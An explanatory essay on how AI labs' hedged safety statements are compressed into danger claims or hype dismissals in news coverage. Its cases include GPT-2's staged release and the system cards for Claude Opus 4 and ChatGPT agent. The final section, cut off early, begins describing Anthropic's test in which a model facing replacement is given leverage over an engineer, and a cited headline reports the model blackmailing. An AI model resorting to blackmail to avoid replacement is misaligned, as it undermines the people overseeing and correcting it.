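# How cautious statements from AI labs are reported: lost uncertainty, danger claims and charges of hype

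## What do AI labs say when they are unsure about a risk?

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since at least 2019, they have sometimes issued precautionary statements, in which they announce protective steps before knowing whether a danger is real or how large it is. A lab may hold a model back from the public, add filters that block certain requests, or pause some of its own work, and explain that its tests left a question open. These statements rely on hedges, which are words, conditions or caveats that limit a claim, such as "may", "in this test" or "we cannot rule out". Journalists and commentators then retell the statements in far fewer words, and most people see only these shorter versions.

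Labs that are unsure about a risk express caution mainly in how they release a model, in the technical documents they publish about it, and in rules that call for extra safeguards once a model may have reached a certain level of ability.

### Staged and restricted releases

In a staged release, a lab publishes a model in steps, from smaller or more restricted versions to the full one, so that people can observe the effects between steps. OpenAI described the method in a May 2019 update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of the text-generating model GPT-2. Labs still release models in steps, sometimes with little time between them to observe the effects. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations received it first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model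 aces the benchmarks* (2026). Some staggering is ordinary product rollout, and readers can tell whether it is also a precaution only from the lab's stated reason.

In a restricted release, the lab gives a model only to chosen partners instead of the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. By November, the approach had changed, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. A journalist could truthfully write either that Anthropic had released the underlying model to everyone or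 that it had restricted access to it.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a lab's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics including weapons, cyberattacks and the model's honesty. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside groups ran others. OpenAI publishes its cards as long web documents that open with a short overview.

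Even committed readers skip parts of these documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the cards as they appear, headed one passage of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and told readers to expect little on whatever had not changed much. Skipping a caveat can change what a number means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and it cautions that the rates do not represent average use. Anyone who quotes such a rate without that caution will make the model look much worse than it is in daily use. The cards also change after publication, so reporters who write on launch day cannot include cautions added later. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its behaviour tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish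 reliability across settings".

Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report covering all its current models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets out the procedure. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The company's board and an oversight trust then receive it. Outside review is compulsory only in some circumstances, so in most cases the lab judges its own risks. The intended readers include the public and Anthropic's employees.

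These reports use finely graded terms for likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed harmful tendencies that show up across many situations. It supports that judgement with four narrower arguments, two of which conclude only "somewhat unlikely". A specialist can see from this which arguments Anthropic thinks are weaker, but a news story would have room for hardly any of this detail.

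### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

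Anthropic's rulebook has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that might sabotage important work, and one for AI that could automate or greatly speed up research. The lower weapons threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them.

A lab can apply stricter protections without knowing whether its model has reached the threshold for them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied protections called ASL-3 and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The rules at the time required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic said that moving early let it test and improve the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove them if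 the model turned out to be less capable. The protections were therefore evidence that Anthropic could not show the model was safe without them, but much weaker evidence that it was dangerous.

Sometimes a lab never settles whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time on that question when it already has the relevant safeguards in place.

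Deciding that a model is below a threshold also takes judgement, so a lab that is unsure may understate a risk. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes these decisions as "a function of vibes" but grants that most of them turn out well. The exception, in Mowshowitz's view, is Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed the research threshold. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. One of Anthropic's tests for the threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI.

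The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. Under its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it commits to the industry-wide measures only under certain conditions. OpenAI now uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, so some of the cautious wording in such documents is presumably there for regulators.

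### The five parts of a careful statement

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a statement of about 600 words on Astra, which it had not yet released. The statement is a good example because it contains everything a reader needs to judge the warning. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before.

| Part | What it tells the reader | OpenAI on Astra |
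|---|---|---|
| Finding | What the lab observed | Significant advances in coding and cybersecurity |
| Conditions | How the lab observed it | Preliminary internal tests over a few days, with expert assessments |
| Confidence | How sure the lab is | It "cannot rule out" the Critical level |
| Scope | Which model version and which risk | One upcoming model, and cyberattacks only |
| Reason for the action | Why the lab acted when it did | Security should suit a Critical model while testing continues |

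A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra could do one of these things, but it had not found that Astra could do either.

Compression is the shortening of a statement as people retell it, so that one or more of the five parts drops out. Suppose a lab writes the following:

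> Last week we tested an early version of our next model with its safeguards switched off, and it broke into three of twenty practice networks. We do not know whether the finished model could attack real ones. We are limiting access while we find out.

One news site runs the headline "New AI can hack into real networks". This exaggerates the finding and leaves out the practice networks, the early version and the "we do not know". It is a danger claim, a report that presents an uncertain risk as an established one. A second site runs "Lab locks away its 'too dangerous' AI in latest publicity stunt". This leaves out the finding as well as those details, and replaces the lab's reason for acting with a different motive. It is a hype dismissal, a report or comment that treats a precautionary statement as publicity and therefore discounts the risk.

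The two headlines contradict each other, but they can have the same cause. The lab wrote that it did not know yet, which is awkward to put in a headline, so each writer supplied a verdict instead. This could easily happen with a real result. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed could run covert influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared too easy to separate strong models from one another, and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive". A writer could turn it into a danger claim by reporting only the score, or dismiss the test by reporting only its weaknesses.

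The Astra case includes a real danger claim. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold. The next day's coverage included eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), a headline that left out "may" and referred to several models instead of one.

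Dismissive coverage is just as easy to find. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) covered the news for the technology site Android Authority under the headline *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The headline suggests opportunism, but the summary below it is more balanced and mentions resignations and security disclosures that might give a company genuine reason for concern.

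### When shortening does no harm

A short news report can leave things out and still be accurate. Coulton's (2025) Bloomberg Government item, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, is only about sixty words long. It omits most of the five parts but keeps the one whose omission would have changed the meaning, because the words "planning as though" show that OpenAI was acting on an assumption.

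The useful test of a news report is whether someone who read only the report would come away with a different belief from someone who read the lab's original statement. Counting missing hedges is a poor test, because a journalist who drops a lab's hedge on a trivial point misleads nobody.

Labs do not always write cautiously, so their statements have to be read as written. In launch posts and interviews, where they are promoting a product, they can speak with great confidence about what a model can do. Their summaries can also be firmer than the full text. At the front of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and added that it held its judgement on these weapons risks with some uncertainty. Thirteen pages later it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passed that threshold, and that it had "conservatively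 treated" earlier models as if they did. A journalist who relied on the summary would have repeated Anthropic's own shift in emphasis. Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", which preserves the doubt.

Sometimes a lab also becomes sure about a risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model "meets our Critical threshold". A headline saying that Astra had reached the Critical level would have been accurate from that day, but on 19 August it would have overstated OpenAI's certainty.

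## What did OpenAI say about GPT-2 in 2019, and what was reported?

GPT-2 continues a story or article from its opening by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Within days, news outlets were calling GPT-2 "too dangerous" to release, although the announcement does not contain the word "dangerous". Some researchers were calling the decision to withhold the full model a publicity stunt.

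### What OpenAI wrote

All five parts of a careful statement appear in the announcement by OpenAI, scattered through a long post.

| Part | OpenAI on GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Finding | Coherent text over a page or more, but with repetition, sudden changes of topic and mistakes such as fires burning under water |
| Conditions | Hand-picked samples; a good one took a few tries, and on familiar topics about half were reasonable |
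| Confidence | "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" |
| Scope | Large language models in general, and their use for deception, abuse and spam |
| Reason for the action | An "experiment" to give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish, with a further public discussion in six months |

OpenAI wrote much more about what GPT-2 could do than about how much harm it could cause. It said it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It came closest to testing misuse when it trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, producing a version that could write new reviews with a chosen star rating. OpenAI also conceded that other researchers could reproduce its work, so it hoped to gain time by withholding the model and did not expect to keep the technology out of circulation.

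OpenAI's doubt was easy to miss. In the second paragraph, OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model and did not suggest that it was unsure. It expressed doubt only near the end, under a heading about release strategy, and only about its decision. It never plainly said that it did not know whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

### The press briefing

According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance, and they agreed not to publish until a set time on 14 February. Such embargoes are routine. These journalists received OpenAI's hedges, since the email included its statement that the decision was an experiment and its admission of doubt. About half of the email concerned GPT-2, and half concerned the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The Next Web thought that mixing the two caused much of the confusion that followed. OpenAI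 later explained that it had not meant to suggest it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it had not been completely sure that the model was safe and was more concerned about text generators in general.

Some of OpenAI's reasons for seeking press attention emerged only later, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff. A senior member of OpenAI recalled that in January 2019 Google had published a post listing "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system. OpenAI expected Google to release such systems in the normal way, and wanted to shape the discussion first. The same person said that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing", meant to show that a lab could break the habit of publishing everything. OpenAI's staff expected a hostile reaction.

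### The headlines and the articles

The first headlines varied a good deal. The Verge ran *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019), which left out the precaution. The Guardian ran "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". This kept some uncertainty with "may", but it applied the concern to this one model instead of language models in general, and attributed to OpenAI a judgement that the announcement does not contain. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) also kept "may", and put the disputed phrase in quotation marks.

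Other outlets dropped the "may". Wired called GPT-2 "Too Dangerous to Make Public", a phrase that Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described as Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements. On 17 February TechCrunch published *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, without saying in the headline who considered it too dangerous. The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release* attributed that judgment to OpenAI. All three are danger claims that left out the confidence and scope parts of the announcement and changed the reason for the action from an experiment under uncertainty to a response to a known danger.

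Headlines could also mislead without the word "dangerous". OpenAI had applied the word "malicious" to what people might do with the technology. In the BBC News headline *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI* (Lee, 2019), it describes the system itself, although the report's first sentence correctly explains that the technology "might be used" for malicious purposes. Ars Technica's *Researchers, scared by their own work, hold back "deepfakes for text" AI* (2019) replaced OpenAI's stated reason with fear. Eight days after the announcement, Aaron Mak's Slate article *When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?* (2019) used the phrase "too dangerous to release" to raise a general question.

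Nearly all of these headlines omitted GPT-2's failures. One example is MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), although the wording in the article's web address is different and ends in "plenty of gibberish".

The articles were usually better than their headlines. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, whose full headline calls the generator "Too Dangerous to Release", reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples half the time and struggled with technical subjects. It also mentioned the discussion planned for six months later. IFLScience's *This AI text generator is so terrifyingly good at creating fake news* said the team was holding the model back "at least for now". TechRadar's *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release* described a system that "could be dangerous in the wrong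 hands", and quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, on the need to experiment to find out what such models can do. CNN's *This AI is so good at writing* quoted one professor who thought the decision to withhold the model made sense and another who did not.

Even so, Gizmodo, TechRadar and CNN all left out OpenAI's admission that it might be making the wrong decision. Their readers would have learned that GPT-2 was imperfect and that experts disagreed about it, but would still have thought OpenAI was more confident than it was.

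OpenAI's staff contributed to this impression. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the team had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily", which was more alarming than anything in the announcement. A journalist who heard that in an interview had some reason to write a stronger headline.

### The researchers' objections

Many researchers thought the risk was small or nothing new. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told CNN, "I roll my eyes at that, frankly." He pointed out that similar language models were already public and that paying people to write fake reviews was cheap.

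The briefing also caused anger. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers Gardner knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. The Next Web paraphrased Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, as being more worried about fake news about AI than about fake news written by AI.

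Some critics went further and suggested that OpenAI's real motive was publicity. In March, KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI knew reporters liked stories about dangerous AI, so it withheld the model to get more coverage and make its safety work look more valuable. The evidence was that OpenAI had approached journalists and cared about its reputation. Both claims were true, but they would also be true of a lab that sincerely wanted a public debate.

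Shevlane's interviews support part of the theory. OpenAI wanted attention, and it chose a symbolic act. But the interviewees also described colleagues who were alarmed by the samples and urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. The interviewees have an interest in defending the decision, so their recollections cannot settle what OpenAI's motive was, but they make it less likely that OpenAI invented the worry for the press.

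Shevlane also explains why researchers were quick to suspect hype. Academic researchers compete for credit, and many already felt that company labs took too much of it. A lab that warns about a new ability has to say that the ability is new, which is also how researchers claim a breakthrough. GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale, so critics heard the warning as an inflated claim of scientific achievement. On Shevlane's account, some of those who dismissed the warning as hype did so for reasons that had little to do with whether GPT-2 could cause harm.

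The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had prevented outside researchers from making their own. It took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the phrase comes from, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes. EFF argued that GPT-2 had no equivalent of the software maker, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. It was right about the date, since OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

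Delip Rao, another researcher, made a similar objection in November, after the full release. Gizmodo reported Rao's remark that the words "too dangerous" had been used casually, with little thought or experimentation. The complaint about the lack of experiments was fair, at least for February. But the words came from the coverage, and by November even a specialist was treating them as part of OpenAI's case.

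Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave a more mixed judgement the day after the announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) quoted OpenAI's admission of doubt and observed that "even they don't claim to be confident of this concern". Howard estimated that another organisation would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to build an equivalent model, so withholding GPT-2 would give people some time to prepare. But Howard thought that withholding it would do little to stop the most serious threat, a disinformation campaign run by a foreign government, and would leave smaller groups without the tools to build defences. Howard's conclusion about whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

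### OpenAI's replies

Clark told critics on Twitter that the purpose was to have this conversation, and asked how anyone should assess the risk of a system whose abilities emerge only through testing. Miles Brundage, who also worked on policy at OpenAI, defended the decision in The Verge's follow-up, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), saying that OpenAI wanted to err on the side of caution because releasing the full model would be "irreversible". This argument is stronger than the one in the announcement, because OpenAI could publish a withheld model later but could not recall a published one. Under uncertainty, waiting therefore had some value even if the risk later proved small.

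Neither reply answered EFF's objection. Even when a lab has good reason to wait, it may still owe the public a better explanation of what it is waiting to find out.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In February it said only that it was not releasing the full model, and it adopted the term "staged release" in May. A February headline saying OpenAI would not release GPT-2 was incomplete, because a small version was available, but it described OpenAI's stated decision fairly well.

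Meanwhile OpenAI and four research institutions gathered some of the evidence that the announcement had lacked. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University experiment in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. By November the Cornell team had scored the three larger models for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two as one reason for releasing the full model.

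Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but warned that this was too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had suggested that a practical system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. The difference matters on a large scale because a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing would raise 50,000 false alarms for every million genuine posts.

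OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, some forum users had talked about misusing GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and nobody appeared to be writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that the threat from less skilled users was not as immediate as OpenAI had thought. They attribute the talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention after the first release.

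### Did withholding the model work?

A staged release gains time only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had built a copy and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that labs needed to be able to delay a release without ridicule because later systems might be far more dangerous. Leahy agreed and kept the model private. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.

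In August, two graduate students from Brown University released a copy of the full-sized model, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one of its own. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" and estimates that it delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months.

Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like it were the best tools for recognising their own text. In the same article, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed research body whose members included OpenAI, called the experiment useful for starting a debate. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release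 of a similar model, approved of the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### What the lack of misuse can show

The evidence is too weak to show that OpenAI's caution was foolish, though many people concluded this when OpenAI did not observe the harms it had imagined. For most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the absence of misuse is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. OpenAI was also watching public forums, where governments and organised criminals would be unlikely to discuss their plans. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

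For the same reasons, the record cannot show that withholding the model prevented any harm. Perhaps few people would have misused the full model even if it had been available from the first day. But a precaution against an uncertain risk can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. Whether this one was reasonable depends on how likely and how serious misuse looked in February, when OpenAI made the decision, and on how much a few months' delay would hold back other researchers. OpenAI published no estimate of either, so outsiders could not check its judgement. That objection does not depend on what happened after February.

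### How people have retold the story

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, February's headlines made it look as if the company had contradicted itself. Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) used "too dangerous" almost as a fixed label for the model. Readers who had seen only the earlier danger claims would naturally have concluded that OpenAI either was being reckless now or had exaggerated before. The belief that it exaggerated has lasted, and people still cite GPT-2 when they dismiss newer warnings.

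*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a research paper, accurately says in one sentence that OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the model. Popular retellings are often less accurate. The blog post *AI Is Too Dangerous So They Hid It?* (June 2026) states that OpenAI declared it would "never" release the finished model. OpenAI made no such declaration, and it released the model in 2019. *It's Alchemy*, an undated essay from Arrowsmith Press, correctly quotes the announcement but adds that OpenAI told the press GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public", words that Changelog had identified in 2019 as Wired's interpretation.

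In March 2025, OpenAI published a post on its approach to safety that presented its handling of GPT-2 as a product of an older way of thinking. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage, who had since left the company, objected publicly, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage said that "none" of the caution had rested on the idea of a sudden leap, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps had anticipated the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommended. He feared that the new account would set a standard under which labs would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act and would "otherwise, just keep shipping".

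Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 mostly support him. The announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and it does not mention a sudden leap to human-level AI. There is some basis for OpenAI's later account, though. Clark said in August 2019 that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Shevlane's interviewees also described GPT-2 as practice for more powerful systems. But the senior OpenAI member who explained this to Shevlane spoke of rapid progress over the following years, and a lab can prepare for that without expecting a sudden leap.

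## How are the warnings in system cards reported?

Critics of the GPT-2 announcement complained that OpenAI had listed worries instead of publishing tests. By 2025 labs were publishing detailed tests, but their warnings still changed as people retold them. Two kinds of warning were especially easy to misreport. In the first, a lab adds safeguards to a model as if it were dangerous, without having established that it is. In the second, a lab describes how a model behaved in an invented situation, and people retell it as something that really happened.

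### Acting on a risk that a lab cannot rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. These are mainly tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in the system card that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", meaning that the model might give people with only basic scientific training significant help with such weapons. The company called the protections "a precautionary, provisional action".

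"Rule out" has a technical meaning here. Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities are rule-out tests. If a model does badly enough on one, Anthropic concludes that the model lacks the ability, but a good score does not prove that the model has it. To show that, Anthropic needs a rule-in test, which is harder to pass and usually involves human volunteers. On one set of virology tasks, for example, a score below 50 per cent ruled the ability out, a score above 80 per cent ruled it in, and anything between meant that more testing was needed. Anthropic's overall verdict on Opus 4 was also in between, neither a rule-out nor a rule-in.

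One trial shows how close the judgement was. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated the improvement as 2.53 times. By its own analysis, an improvement of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and one of five times or more would add significant risk. The result was below the first threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the danger out. The groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true improvement could easily have been larger, though it could also have been smaller. Every participant ran into what Anthropic called critical failures.

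The case for acting on such a result resembles Brundage's argument about GPT-2, that a lab can undo a precaution but not a release. Unnecessary filters would block some harmless requests and use extra computing power until Anthropic switched them off, whereas a lack of necessary filters might let the model help someone build a weapon. Waiting for certainty would also cause delay, and according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it.

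A lab can nearly always find something it cannot rule out, especially if its tests are poor, which weakens this reasoning. But in this case the phrase did distinguish between models. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched alongside Opus 4, improved people's scores by only 1.70 times, and Anthropic ruled out the same danger for it. Anthropic also ruled out the next level of danger for both models.

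Anthropic made part of this decision before it had the test results. After launching its previous model, it decided to give the next one these protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary", and it later cited Opus 4's results as a further reason.

### How a safeguard became a finding

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it was classifying the model "as a Level 3" on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" Anthropic had chosen Level 3 safeguards as a precaution and had said only that it could not rule out the higher risk. The article applies the level to the model itself and presents the precaution as a finding that the model poses that risk. This is a danger claim, although the article doesn't exaggerate any test result.

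Anthropic had made the mistake easier. The card's abstract announces the ASL-3 decision without a hedge, and the clearest statements of doubt come on the tenth and eleventh of its roughly 120 pages. The chapter on weapons tests opens with a box listing the ASL-3 Standard as "required" for Opus 4. That was correct, because Anthropic's rules also covered cases where it was unsettled whether a model had crossed the threshold, but a reader who did not know the rules would naturally take "required" to mean that Opus 4 had crossed it.

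A short report could still get this right. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explained that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold but that Anthropic could not rule out level 3 risks. The first half is slightly too reassuring, since Anthropic had not determined whether the model passed the threshold, but the second half corrects it. The word "future-proofs" in the headline also conveys that Anthropic wanted the protections working early.

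Some coverage combined separate warnings about weapons and blackmail, though Axios kept them apart. Notebookcheck wrote that the frequency of blackmail in Anthropic's tests "underscores why" the company shipped Opus 4 under Level 3 protections. Anthropic had adopted those protections in response to the weapons tests, and had judged that the model's misbehaviour in other tests did not amount to a major new risk. Notebookcheck's readers would have thought the company was much more alarmed about blackmail than it was.

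### OpenAI's "High" classification

Two months later OpenAI faced the same problem with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and complete tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states in its introduction that OpenAI had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm. In the next sentence OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Unlike the doubts in the GPT-2 announcement, this hedge was hard to miss, because OpenAI repeated it in the chapter on biological tests and in the last paragraph of a summary page of only a few paragraphs.

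OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if each one looked minor. This reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the last, since a lab that does so might never find a step large enough to count.

The test results were mixed. On ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged one and a half. On a set of virology problems, it did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. "No definitive evidence" describes these results only loosely. The phrase would also fit a model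 with almost no evidence against it or a great deal, so a reader has to go through the tests to learn which.

The certainty of the coverage can vary greatly within one article. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported the classification for Fortune. The headline states the ability as a fact, although the article's web address has "could aid". In the opening sentence, Nolan writes that the product helps people book travel and "just maybe" build a biological weapon. The next paragraph explains the classification by stating that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which turns the definition of the threshold into a description of the model. Further down, Nolan quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that "we can't say for sure", and Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, explains that the company lacked definitive evidence.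 Readers had to continue past the first two paragraphs to understand OpenAI's position.

Barak had also written that "the risk is very real", in response to people who think that AI in general adds nothing to biological risk. Barak could consistently believe that and still be unsure about this model. In a news story the two statements look contradictory, and the firmer one makes a better headline.

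Semafor's three-paragraph *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) includes in its first sentence the "might" that its headline leaves out. It then reports that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Semafor omitted the first half of the sentence it was quoting, in which OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of such an ability, though "potentially" keeps some of the doubt. Semafor gave designing a virus as an example of the harm, but experts who tested the model for OpenAI had found that it gave no significant help with designing new biological threats beyond what existing resources offer.

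IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures to Prevent* went further, reporting that OpenAI had "officially classified" the agent as "a high bio-risk tool". This drops the "treat as" and confuses capability with risk. OpenAI tested what the model could do without safeguards by giving many of its testers a version trained not to refuse. The public version refused dangerous requests and came with systems to flag suspicious ones. A highly capable model may pose a low risk if those safeguards work, and the classification does not show whether they do.

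Specialists had less trouble preserving the uncertainty. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works on nuclear and biological security, kept the hedge because it was praising OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk".

In August, OpenAI again wrote that it did not have definitive evidence, this time in the system card for GPT-5. The sentence was almost identical to the one about ChatGPT agent. It was probably accurate, but a reporter comparing the two cards could not tell from it whether OpenAI had become more or less worried.

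### The blackmail test

The best-known result in the Opus 4 card comes from a test in which Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

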